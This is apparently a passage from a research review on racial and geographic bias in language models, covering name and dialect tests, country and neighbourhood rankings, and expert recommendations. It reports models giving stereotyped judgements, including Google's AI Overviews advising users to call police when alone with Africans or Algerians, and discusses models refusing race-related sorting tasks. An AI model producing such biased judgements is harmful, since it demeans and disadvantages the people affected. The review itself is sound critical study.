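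Törnberg compares the Asian profile to the "bamboo ceiling", the barrier that keeps many Asian Americans out of senior positions despite a reputation for ability. A model with these leanings would tend to rank Asian-associated names higher on a list of the most intelligent people and lower on a list of the best leaders.

Only some of the gaps fit well with Törnberg's conclusion that they mirror racial stereotypes. All 19 models rated Asian-associated names as less self-disciplined, although Americans more often stereotype Asian people as diligent. Eighteen models rated Arab-associated names as less angry, which Törnberg acknowledges is the opposite of the usual stereotype. With 39 traits to choose from, it is also fairly easy to find a few that match a stereotype after seeing the results.

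The penalty on self-discipline is the most consistent result across groups. For Black-associated names, it remained statistically significant after correction in seven models, which gave an average of 9.2 fewer yes answers per hundred.

Hireability is the exception to the penalties. All 19 models rated Arab- and Black-associated names as more hireable than White ones, and 17 also rated Asian-associated names higher. The gap for Arab-associated names was the largest in the experiment with names, and it remained significant after correction in 12 models. There was no clear gap for Hispanic-associated names. The American employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment favoured White-sounding names, so the models reversed the usual direction of discrimination, as they do in some résumé-screening tests.

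### The same words in another dialect

The results were very different when the clue to race was the way someone wrote. In a second experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The content was the same in both versions, and no name or racial label appeared with the dialect.

The dialect versions received 77 fewer yes answers per hundred texts than the standard versions for professional tone, 69 fewer for sounding educated, 31 fewer for being hireable and 18 fewer for intelligence. All 19 models rated the dialect versions lower on hireability, although all 19 had favoured Black-associated names on that trait. Llama 4 Maverick linked 22% of the dialect introductions with prison and none of the standard ones.

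Tone depends on wording, so the gap in professional tone partly reflects a real difference between the introductions. The results for intelligence and prison are much harder to justify. The test used only 15 pairs of introductions, though, and Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not read like something a person would write.

The method comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and Standardized American English and measured which adjectives each model linked with the writer. The five adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly with speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When it was asked openly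 about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". In hypothetical decisions, the models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often than speakers of Standardized American English.

GPT-2, which was not trained on human feedback, was negative in both tests. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback teaches models to hide their prejudice but doesn't remove it. GPT-4's results contrast sharply between the two tests, but GPT-2 and GPT-4 also differ in size, training text and much else, so comparing them can't show which difference made GPT-4's open answers more flattering.

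### Models that pass one test and fail another

Bai and colleagues found a similar contrast without using dialect. GPT-4 appeared almost unbiased on standard tests. For example, when a question about two people gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly indicated this 98% of the time. Yet in the word-pairing test described earlier, the eight models showed systematic bias on 19 of 21 topics related to race, gender, religion and health. On sexual orientation, the models favoured gay people, so not every bias was against the marginalised group. Larger models were generally more biased.

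The word-pairing score can exaggerate a slight preference. A model that puts "joyful" with one label may continue the pattern and put every other pleasant word there too, which gives it the maximum score however weak the underlying preference was.

A decision test by Bai and colleagues is closer to ranking people. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of two job candidates, then recommended one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the candidate with a White-associated name for the executive position and the candidate with a Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab name for the secretarial one.

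Bai and colleagues then removed the comparison by asking GPT-4 for a yes or no on one assignment for one person at a time. Across all topics, it approved favourable assignments 97% of the time for people from marginalised groups and 93% of the time for others. For unfavourable assignments, the figures were 85% and 59%. Because the gap was much larger for unfavourable assignments, a test of only the favourable ones would misleadingly suggest that GPT-4 slightly preferred marginalised groups. The bias was plain when GPT-4 had to divide one assignment of each kind between two people.

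Törnberg's hireability result may not carry over to rankings, because a model can rate everyone as hireable but has to rank some people below others. The same model could rate Black-associated names as slightly more hireable one at a time and still place them lower in a side-by-side ranking, although Törnberg did not test this.

Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may make comparisons more biased, because people often train models by choosing the better of two answers. This is speculative, since they compare text rather than job candidates.

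### Measuring effort instead of answers

The amount of text a language model writes before answering may be the closest equivalent to the reaction times in the Implicit Association Test. Lee and Lai's 2025 preprint, *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used this measure on five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026.

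Each prompt listed words for two groups and two categories, then gave a rule. In one condition, the rule followed a familiar association, such as European American names with "pleasant" and African American names with "unpleasant". In the other, the rule reversed the pairing. The model then sorted one name according to the rule. Because the rule determined the right answer, Lee and Lai looked only at how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model used to reach it. They ran ten such tests, three of them with racially associated names, and made 12,920 requests to each of the three models they accessed through a developer's service.

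OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule reversed the familiar association. In the three race tests, the difference was between 0.64 and 0.72 standard deviations, which is moderately large. Qwen-3 8B also used more tokens for the reversed rule in all three race tests. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b did so in two, with no significant difference in the third.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite, using 47 to 58 more tokens in the race tests when the rule matched the stereotype. It also refused 21% of its requests, compared with 6% for o3-mini and a single request for DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all the refusals came in the race tests. Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main results because refusals are longer than ordinary answers.

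Claude refused mostly when the rule matched the stereotype, while o3-mini refused mostly when the rule reversed it. Lee and Lai find o3-mini's pattern especially worrying because they see it as a sign that its training suppresses answers that challenge stereotypes. But the reversed rule is also insulting, since it sorts European American names as unpleasant, and o3-mini may have been refusing to do that.

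The token counts are weak evidence of who would come first in a ranking. All five models also used more tokens when they had to sort flowers as unpleasant and insects as pleasant, so the extra effort may be a general response to an odd instruction. The experiment still shows that racial associations affect how some models work even when the instructions fix the answer.

### When a model reasons before it answers

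Reasoning can also change the answers themselves. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-pairing test on newer models, with and without reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias and tested each 50 times. A score of 1 again means a complete stereotype.

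| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The drop is clearest for Claude because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so something other than reasoning could explain part of the difference. Reasoning made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama.

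Apsel and Jones also tested associations unrelated to social groups. "Cause", for example, is a neutral word, but it often appears near words for bad things, such as "damage" and "illness". Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any of the models. Apsel and Jones infer that reasoning may bring in values a model learned in training, which cover racial stereotypes but not the word "cause".

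The differences between topics fit that idea. Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, and almost no effect on the association between skin tone and good or bad words, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have so many other meanings. But reasoning seems to help only in some models. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found biased associations in all ten models they tested, strongest for race, and step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce them.

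### Does post-training correct only what people check?

Törnberg offers an explanation for why the models favour minority names on hireability but penalise them on self-discipline. Anyone can submit the same application under the names Lakisha and Emily and compare the results, so developers have a strong reason to train that difference away, and they may have overcorrected. Few people check how a model rates Lakisha's self-discipline or how it judges a dialect, so on this account post-training leaves those associations in place.

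This partial correction is plausible, but it doesn't explain all of Törnberg's results. Developers who wanted to prevent hiring discrimination would presumably have tried to protect Hispanic applicants too, yet Hispanic-associated names got no advantage. The models may have rated Arab-associated names as more hireable simply because they also rated them as more intelligent and more ambitious. That explanation can't account for the results for Black-associated names, which the models rated as more hireable despite rating them as less ambitious, less confident and less self-disciplined.

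Törnberg's study tested only post-trained models. Sun and colleagues could better test the effect of post-training because they compared Llama 3 before and after it. After post-training, the 70B model rejected explicit statements linking "black" with bad things, but matched "black" with bad words more often than before.

To find out why, the researchers copied the smaller 8B model's internal activity for "black" and "white" into a new prompt about whether a word referred to race or colour. They then measured which answer became more likely, with positive scores for colour and negative scores for race. The post-trained model scored 0.188 for "black" and "white" in the word-pairing prompts, almost the same as when prompted to treat the words purely as colours (0.189). Names such as DeShawn and Jake scored −0.345. Before post-training, all three scores were close to zero.

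Sun and colleagues then made the model treat the words as racial. When they inserted internal activity from the phrase "Race: black and white", the share of answers matching "black" with bad words fell from 97% to 71%. When they trained the model's early layers further on 431 examples about race, the share fell to 42% (50% would be neutral). Agreement with openly racist statements also dropped, from 61% to 12%.

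This is fairly strong evidence that Llama 3 has a correction for racial bias that depends on whether the model represents a word as racial. The evidence from further training is less convincing than the evidence from inserted activity, because the training examples described discrimination against Black people and may have taught the model more than how to recognise race.

Partial correction could also explain why dialect produces so much more bias than names, if models don't treat dialect as a racial cue. It doesn't explain the gaps that Törnberg found with names alone. Names such as DeShawn removed Llama's bias in the word pairings, yet Black-associated names still drew fewer "warm" answers in Törnberg's biographies. Partial correction could account for this only if it depended on the question as well as the cue, reducing bias in questions about hiring or guilt but not in questions about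 warmth.

Evidence from individual stages of post-training is mixed. Yahia and colleagues tested a small model, OLMo 2 1B, as it went through training on example answers, then training on preferences, then reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in 56.7% of racial sentence pairs after the first stage and in 55.3% to 56.5% after the later ones. These results fit the idea that post-training leaves associations unchanged, but they don't show whether the same stages corrected any visible bias.

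*Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested a later OLMo model on hiring decisions at each stage of training and found that post-training can increase bias in a visible judgement. Age bias grew by 5% when the model learned from example answers, and hardly changed afterwards. The weight the model gave to applicants' qualifications also increased most at that stage. A model that learns to use more of the information about applicants may also make more use of their age.

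That suggests an explanation other than partial correction. Post-training might make models more decisive, so that a weak association that was once lost among random or muddled answers now shows up consistently. This could explain why Llama's word pairings became more biased, particularly since Sun and colleagues recorded only the model's preferred answer and not how close the alternatives were. It doesn't explain why Llama came to agree less with racist statements.

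Repeating Törnberg's 39 questions on one open model at every stage of training would help separate these explanations. Models that haven't had post-training often don't follow instructions, so the researcher should compare the probabilities of "1" and "0" instead of relying on the written answer. If partial correction is right, the hireability gap should start near zero or against minority names and turn in their favor during post-training, while the gaps in warmth and self-discipline barely change. If greater decisiveness is the cause, most gaps should widen without changing direction. If minority names already have an advantage in hireability before post-training, it must come from the original training text, which includes plenty of writing about fair hiring.

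A fourth possibility is that models detect from the matched texts that they are being tested for discrimination. Researchers could check this by putting each biography in a separate prompt and seeing whether the hireability advantage shrinks. Törnberg has published the code and data, and OLMo's developer has released the model's intermediate versions, so outside researchers could run both experiments.

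## Rankings of countries and cities by the qualities of their people

A skewed ranking of places can easily become a skewed ranking of racial groups, because racial and ethnic makeup differs between countries, regions and neighbourhoods. This can happen even when the prompt contains no personal names, such as when someone asks a language model which country has the smartest people.

In the largest test of such rankings, *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham gave 20.3 million forced choices to GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model that Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo tested with names. In many of the resulting rankings, rich countries came near the top and African countries near the bottom, with notable exceptions.

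### How the choices became rankings

Kerche and colleagues wrote 311 questions, most of them deliberately vague. A typical prompt was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" Some questions, like that one, relate loosely to official statistics, while others, such as which country has smellier people, have no connection to them. In a separate instruction, the researchers told the model to reply with only the name of the place, ending with "You have to pick one."

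They asked about every pair of places in both orders because, in early tests, the model always chose the first country for some questions. For 197 countries, this takes 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries per question. They did the same for the states of the US and Brazil, for 91 American cities and 79 British ones, and for neighbourhoods within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. Together, these come to 65,328 queries per question, or about 20.3 million for all 311 questions.

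A country gained a point for each rival it beat in both orders and lost a point for each rival that beat it in both. If the winner changed with the order, neither country gained or lost a point. Scores could range from −196 to 196, and countries with different records could have the same score. For example, a country with 120 wins, 50 losses and 26 ties would score 70, as would one with 70 wins and 126 ties.

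This rule keeps position bias from producing a winner, but it doesn't account for how strong each preference is. Kerche and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0.1. This makes the log-odds of a choice ten times as large as at a temperature of 1. A model that would choose Germany 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 chooses it 98% of the time at 0.1, so a mild preference can count as much as an overwhelming one.

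The low temperature also helps explain why the model gave the same answer to a repeated query 97% of the time. This consistency means the rankings are not just noise, but it does not show that they are accurate, because a model can repeat a stereotype as consistently as a fact.

The choices did not always form a consistent order. A model might choose country A over B and B over C, but then C over A. Kerche and colleagues found such contradictions in every model they checked, so they compared all the pairs, but they don't report how common the contradictions were. If they checked each pair in only one order, position bias could be the cause. The model may also have changed its criterion from pair to pair, for example by comparing school results in one case and scientific prizes in another. The final ranking doesn't show these contradictions, because three countries that beat one another in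 a circle each gain and lose the same number of points.

About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. In the other 84%, the model picked the same country regardless of which was listed first. Its preferences between countries were apparently much stronger than those Bhetwal and colleagues found between bare names in other small models.

Ties and refusals were most common for insulting personal traits, such as ugliness, stupidity, laziness and stinginess, and least common for conditions of a whole society, such as safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues strongly suspect that training on human feedback taught the model to avoid insulting people. That would fit the idea that post-training mainly corrects what people check, because a question about a country's stupidity looks offensive and one about its safety doesn't. But Kerche and colleagues count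 ties and refusals together, and a tie may only mean that the model had no clear view on which of two countries is stingier.

### Which places came first and last

The table shows some of the rankings.

| Question | Near the top | Near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter people | High-income countries, China, India | Most of Africa, with Chad last |
| More artsy people | France (first), much of Western Europe and the Americas | Much of Africa, the Arabian Peninsula, parts of Central Asia |
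| Better bread | France (first) | Sub-Saharan Africa, the Arabian Peninsula |
| Better musicians | Brazil, Nigeria | Western Sahara (last) |
| Better vibes | Costa Rica (first) | North Korea (last) |
| Happier population, US states only | Pacific and New England states | Deep South |

Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries to rank above the middle on the map for "smarter". National income can't fully explain this, because India ranked in the top group despite having a lower income per person than Botswana or Gabon. The difference could come from India's reputation for producing engineers, the amount of English text about India, or a racial stereotype about Africans. Kerche and colleagues did not compare their rankings with figures for income, schooling or anything else, so their results can't show which of these explanations is right.

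Within Brazil, the model also rated people in São Paulo, Minas Gerais and the Federal District as smarter than people in northern states such as Amazonas and Maranhão, where most residents are mixed-race, Black or Indigenous. Kerche and colleagues connect this ranking to the long history of linking race with intelligence. The higher-rated places are also richer and get more national media coverage.

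The map for "artsy" has more exceptions. Egypt, Nigeria and Ethiopia ranked higher than most of Africa, while China ranked only in the middle despite its very long artistic tradition. In the rankings for art and bread, countries with small populations, such as Brunei and the Marshall Islands, ranked lowest. The Marshall Islands' low rank for bread seems more likely to come from a shortage of English text about its bread than from a stereotype.

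The University of Oxford's press office reported in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* that ChatGPT tended to choose higher-income regions as "better", "smarter" or "happier". The maps only partly support this. Rich countries did well on questions about ability, including one about entrepreneurial spirit, but Costa Rica came first for vibes and Iran for poetry. This loosely resembles the mixed stereotypes in which a group seems warm but not very capable.

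### Beauty and friendliness within countries

The clearest racial pattern appears in comparisons of neighbourhoods. When Kerche and colleagues asked where people were more beautiful in New York, London and Rio, the model favoured neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents. It ranked the same neighbourhoods lower when asked where people were uglier, more ignorant or smellier. This rules out one innocent explanation, that the model names the more famous neighbourhood whatever the question, because a famous neighbourhood would then come first for both beauty and ugliness.

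These results still don't separate the effect of race from that of wealth. White neighbourhoods in these cities tend to be richer, and Kerche and colleagues give no statistics showing whether the results differ by race among equally rich neighbourhoods.

Their paper doesn't rank places by friendliness, but they published their full results on a website, and journalists have reported some related scores for American cities. In Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio*, San Antonio ranks first of 91 cities for hospitality but low for education. Most people in San Antonio are Hispanic, so this could be another case of a group being rated as kind but less capable. It could equally reflect the whole South's reputation for hospitality, which Axios mentions as a benign stereotype.

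Philadelphia ranked high for unfriendly people and scored 87 for annoying ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are annoying, but we have the best sandwiches and iconic branding* (2026). With 91 cities, the highest possible score is 90, which Philadelphia reached for sandwiches. The rankings can be inconsistent when a question is reversed. Philadelphia scored 77 for "more discrimination" and −33 for "less discrimination", but the second score would have been close to −77 if the model had applied one standard to both questions.

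Mississippi ranked as the state with the laziest people. The researchers told reporters that this might stem from historic prejudice against Black people and the Deep South. That is plausible because Mississippi has a larger share of Black residents than any other state, but it is also one of the poorest states, and people often stereotype the poor as lazy.

Some wealthy cities also scored badly on certain qualities. San Francisco, one of the richest cities in the country, scored badly for attractive residents and sense of community in Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026). San Diego, also fairly rich, ranked low for sense of community and hard workers in Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego* (2026). Local reputation seems to affect the rankings, as well as wealth and race.

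### Five proposed sources of bias

Kerche and colleagues sort their results into five overlapping kinds of bias:

- **Availability bias** favours places with plenty of accessible text, especially in English.
- **Pattern bias** favours places whose names often appear near the quality in question, as when many people write about "smart Finns".
- **Averaging bias** reduces many different accounts of a place to one summary.
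- **Trope bias** repeats familiar stereotypes, such as the stingy Scot, that are too mild for developers to filter out.
- **Proxy bias** replaces a vague quality with something people can count.

Of these, proxy bias is the most useful for understanding how a model might choose a criterion when none is stated. Nobody can measure a nation's entrepreneurial spirit directly, but investors and journalists count start-ups and venture capital. If the model relies on what they write, the United States and Israel will rank high, as they did. Those counts omit someone who starts an unregistered market stall in Lagos, though that also shows plenty of entrepreneurial spirit.

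Kerche and colleagues offer similar explanations for other questions. GPT-4o-mini's ranking of American states by happiness resembles maps of life expectancy, outdoor recreation and median income. A person who thought happiness depended mainly on close communities might order the states differently. The number of UNESCO sites could stand in for artistic heritage, and the level of sulphur dioxide in the air could stand in for how pleasant a place smells. The model learned from text and doesn't look these figures up, so a statistic can affect the answer only if people write about it often enough.

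A proxy can produce a racial skew even if the model has no direct association between race and the quality. Suppose a model rates the beauty of a neighbourhood's residents by how expensive the neighbourhood is. Expensive neighbourhoods in New York, London and Rio tend to have more white residents, so the model will rate white people as more beautiful. A user who sees only the ranking can't tell that it was based on how expensive the neighbourhoods are.

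One could test this by comparing neighbourhoods with similar rents but different racial make-up. If the model still rated the residents of whiter neighbourhoods as more beautiful, rents could not fully explain the ratings. Kerche and colleagues have not run this test. They call their discussion "interpretive rather than statistically measured" and plan to compare the rankings with other data in later papers.

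For now, the five biases can explain almost any result after the fact. Kerche and colleagues attribute Western Sahara's last place for musicians to the small amount of text about its music, and Iran's first place for poetry partly to a lack of varied text, which lets the fame of poets such as Rumi dominate. Both explanations are reasonable, but the typology does not predict when a shortage of text will raise a country's rank and when it will lower it.

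Earlier research independently supports some of these ideas. Kerche and colleagues describe two such studies, both from 2024. *WorldBench*, by Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, found that language models answer factual questions less accurately about poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, as one would expect if models had learned from less text about those countries. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, by Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, asked models how likable, attractive and intelligent the residents of different places were. The researchers expected random answers, since no data exist on most of these qualities, but the models favoured places with higher incomes.

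### How well the audit describes ChatGPT

OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson told Axios that ChatGPT is "designed to be objective by default" and that research that uses forced choices and older models doesn't reflect typical use or how current models behave. The company also said it continues to improve how ChatGPT handles subjective comparisons.

The objection that the study tested an older model is fair. Kerche and colleagues ran their queries between March and May 2025, and OpenAI has since released several generations of more capable models. They chose GPT-4o-mini because it cost a twentieth as much as the larger GPT-4o, and they report that the two models' choices differed by only 3%. But they compared the models on only one question, which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly. Laws on same-sex marriage give both models an obvious basis for answering that, so the two might agree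 less about beauty or intelligence. OpenAI's statement includes no results from newer models.

Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a model to choose suppresses nuance and ambiguity. When they asked ChatGPT in its ordinary interface for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria instead of one winner, but it still listed only high-income countries, most of them Western. This single exchange doesn't show how often ordinary users get such answers. Forced choices are closer than open-ended questions to how software uses these models, since a program that sorts a list often needs a one-word answer.

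The prompts were also all in English. Language and script affected how the same model ranked names, so a Portuguese or Arabic version of the audit might produce rather different maps.

Some of the rankings may be partly accurate. Countries differ in safety and political stability, and a model that ranks them on these need not be prejudiced. The case for accuracy is weaker when the model ranks countries by whose people are "smarter". Children in Chad get much less schooling than children in Finland, so a model that took "smarter" to mean "better educated" would have a factual reason to put Chad low. But a ranking of schooling doesn't answer a question about how smart people are. If the user had asked about schooling, they would at least know what the ranking meant, and stating a criterion can also change the result.

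Kerche and colleagues decline to call any ranking correct or incorrect, but they claim that bias is an intrinsic feature of generative AI rather than a fault that developers can correct. An audit of one model over three months can't establish that. Their own refusal figures suggest that training can change which comparisons a model refuses.

### Judging a street without a stated viewpoint

A request can also leave out whose standards the model should use. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,000 street photographs from around the world. They asked three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, to describe each scene and score how safe, lively, wealthy, beautiful, boring and depressing it looked. Each model did this once with a neutral prompt and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions.

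They then measured how much each regional description differed in meaning from the neutral one, with zero meaning no difference. The description from the viewpoint of Europe and Northern America differed least, at 0.134, compared with an average of 0.174 for the others. A European or North American viewpoint also shifted scores least from the neutral answer, by 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations, while a sub-Saharan African one shifted them most, by 0.35 to 0.51. Judgements of wealth and safety shifted more than judgements of beauty.

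When nobody specifies a viewpoint, these models judge a street more as they do from a European or American viewpoint than from a Nigerian one. The Nigerian viewpoint here is the models' own idea of how a Nigerian would see the street, which may be a caricature. In the written descriptions, the viewpoint of Oceania, which includes Australia and New Zealand, was tied for furthest from neutral, so the results don't divide neatly between the West and everyone else.

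Nine of the ten regions that the models described least positively were in the Global South, but so were five of the ten they described most positively, including Middle Africa, the region that contains Chad. The models' descriptions were also much more positive than people's. On a set of British and Irish photographs, they averaged between 0.82 and 0.98 for positive tone, compared with 0.39 for descriptions by human volunteers. A model can describe nearly everywhere positively and still rank some places last when it has to compare them.

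### Google's advice about being alone with someone

Reports in August 2026 described a cruder example of different treatment in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google displays above its search results. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) describe testing the problem after a Reddit user noticed it. Their search for "I'm alone with an African" returned advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about an Indian. Hajdari (2026) reports in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* that the same search about a Briton returned a suggestion to make tea.

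These people didn't ask for a ranking or even ask a question, and their searches didn't make clear what they wanted to know. Google's answers presented one companion as someone to talk to and another as a possible danger.

Sometimes the answers differed in degree. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des*, describes a video by a French comedian who searched for "I'm alone with an Italian" and then "I'm alone with an Algerian". The answer about the Italian recommended enjoying the charm but also trusting your intuition if you felt unsafe. The answer about the Algerian gave the police phone number almost immediately.

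These case reports can't show how often Google gave such answers. People are more likely to share a shocking result than a dull one, and the results were inconsistent. A search about a Haitian returned the answer that nationality made no difference. Bhaskar Mitra, who studies information retrieval, got a harmful answer for "am alone with a muslim" but not when he used "christian" or "hindu" instead. He notes in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026) that other users had reported harmful answers about other religions, and that results probably vary with the place, the time and the user.

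Google agreed that the results were not what they should be, but said that the inconsistent warnings "aren't unique to any one group", according to Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*. *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews that told users to call* (2026), from the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks, reports that the company blamed the word "alone" for setting off a safety flag, and that a search about someone from Virginia Beach also returned the warning. If so, ethnicity was not the only trigger. But the search about the Briton also contained the word "alone", so the flag can't by itself explain why that search returned an answer about tea.

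Saliou also tried similar prompts on the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three favoured the Western nationalities in the test over several African ones and presented Roma people as dangerous. Gemini responded to the bare statement, while ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only after Saliou rephrased it as a direct question.

Hajdari reports that by 26 August the same Google searches returned generic replies or requests for more context. Google had changed what users saw within about a week, but the new replies don't show whether the model's underlying associations had also changed.

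## Open requests for the best people

When someone asks for "the top five physicists" without supplying names, the model has to choose the candidates as well as rank them. Researchers have tested these requests mainly by asking models to name experts, because publication records show who works in a field and how often others cite them.

### Asking for leading physicists

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mixtral families for the "top 5 most influential experts in the field". They also asked for a top 100, experts in two subfields, physicists active in the 1950s or the 2000s, early-career and senior researchers, and "statistical twins" of a named person (physicists with a similar academic record). In the top-five prompt, they told the models to order the list by "relevance" but defined neither relevance nor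 influence.

They checked the answers against the records of the American Physical Society (APS), whose journals have published 468,090 authors since 1893. Software guessed each person's gender and ethnicity from their name. In a check on 460 authors, every ethnic label it assigned was correct. But it labelled 99% of the Asian authors and only 63% to 69% of the Black, White and Hispanic ones, leaving the rest as unknown. The Asian share of APS authors therefore looks larger, relative to the other groups, than it is. The same software labelled the recommended names, so the error should affect both sides of the comparison about equally.

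Most of the names the models recommended belonged to real physicists. Relative to their shares of APS authors, all six models under-represented people with Asian names and over-represented people with White names. Most models also slightly over-represented people with Black and Latino names. Researchers based in the United States make up about 30% of APS authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task.

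Four of the six models named only men in their top five. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because women make up 14% of authors in condensed matter and materials physics, the largest subfield. Five authors drawn at random from that subfield would include no women 47% of the time. Three of the four models also returned the same five names throughout the month-long test, so each of them effectively provided only one short list.

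In a sequel with the same main title, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested 22 models, including versions of DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. They asked for "leading scientists in the field of physics" who had published in APS journals, and sent most models each request twice a day for 31 days. Depending on the model, between 63% and 93% of the names matched an APS author. A name passed if anyone in the records had it, so an invented physicist with a common name could count as real.

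To measure how well a list represents the field, they calculated its parity with APS authors:

parity = 1 − ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Each p is a group's share of the list, and each q is its share of APS authors. A parity of 0.7 means that 30% of the people on the list would have to belong to a different group for the list's shares to match those of APS authors. Across the 22 models, parity ranged from 0.54 to 0.70 for gender, from 0.54 to 0.72 for ethnicity and from 0.31 to 0.44 for citations.

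DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest accuracy, at 93%, and tied for the highest ethnic parity, at 0.72, so accuracy and ethnic balance don't have to conflict. But although nearly all the names were real, 28% of the list would have to be replaced with people from other ethnic groups to match the field.

The low parity for citations is less clearly a flaw. Espín-Noboa and Méndez sorted authors into four bands by citations, with the top 5% as the "elite". A list drawn entirely from the elite would score only 0.05, but it might be what someone asking for leading scientists wants.

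### Choosing a comparison group

A list can also look ethnically skewed or fair depending on the comparison group. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 400 have Asian names, but only 20 of the 100 most highly cited do. A model then lists the 20 "best" researchers in the field.

| Asian names on the list | Compared with all researchers (40%) | Compared with highly cited researchers (20%) |
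|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | A quarter of the proportional share | Half the proportional share |
| 4 of 20 | Half the proportional share | Proportional |
| 8 of 20 | Proportional | Twice the proportional share |

No list can be proportional to both groups, because their demographics differ. If 40% of the highly cited researchers also had Asian names, a list with eight Asian names would be proportional to both.

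Barolo and colleagues compared the ethnic mix of the models' lists with that of all APS authors, including people who published a single paper as students. People in the models' top fives averaged above the 90th percentile for publications and citations. Some of the shortage of Asian names could therefore arise because Asian authors make up a smaller share of highly cited authors than of all authors, particularly if more of them are recent arrivals who have had less time to collect citations. Comparing the lists with APS authors whose ages and citation counts are similar would show how much of the gap remains.

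Highly cited researchers aren't a neutral standard either, because citations depend partly on who got a post at a well-known university and who had famous collaborators, and past discrimination can affect both. Comparing a model's list with highly cited researchers makes sense for finding out whether the model adds bias of its own. A conference organiser who wants to know whether the model overlooks good speakers needs to compare the list with a wider group, such as everyone with solid recent work on the topic.

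Some audits have found no significant skew. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) tested Claude, ChatGPT and GLM, a Chinese model, on fields such as artificial intelligence and machine learning. The gender, race and country mix of the recommended scholars did not differ significantly from the actual mix, and scholars from developing countries appeared slightly more often than expected. *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024) reports similar results, including that GLM and ChatGPT-4 recommended a slightly lower share of White scholars than the actual share. The two papers describe such similar tests that they may share data, so I don't count them as independent evidence.

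These audits make it unsafe to assume that every list of experts favours White researchers. They don't refute the findings from physics, because they covered different models and a different field. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that there is no difference, especially with short lists.

### How "best" becomes "most written about"

A model can only name people it has learned about, and it learns most about people who appear often in its training text. In response to an open request, it may therefore leave out obscure people who would at least be on the list if the user supplied the names.

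*Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* tested whether language models recognise 100,000 physicists. Recognition rose strongly with citations, and models recognised women and researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America significantly less often. The study identifies Wikipedia as a possible source of these gaps. If a physicist has no Wikipedia page, a model has one fewer place to learn their name.

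Recommendations can also favor famous people. In Barolo and colleagues' test, about half of Gemma 2's recommendations were Nobel laureates, who make up roughly 0.03% of academics. A Nobel Prize is a sensible sign of influence, but people also write a great deal about laureates, so we can't tell from these lists whether the model relied on influence or on the amount of text.

Requests for early-career researchers show more clearly whether models favor famous people, because fame is a poor guide to who fits the request. In Espín-Noboa and Méndez's test, models often named established physicists when asked for early-career ones, and only 15% of those they named had been publishing for ten years or less. When models were asked for senior physicists, 80% of those they named had been publishing for at least 20 years.

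Models can also use names in place of a criterion they can't apply. When Barolo and colleagues asked for statistical twins of a randomly chosen physicist with a Spanish name, all the Llama models recommended people with Latino names. Some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, named women of colour in influential positions when asked for a physicist twin of the politician Kamala Harris. Harris has no physics record to match, so these models apparently matched her demographics instead.

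This preference for the well-known resembles GPT-4o-mini's preference for much-discussed countries and the preference for popular first names in pairwise choices.

### Web search and requests for diversity

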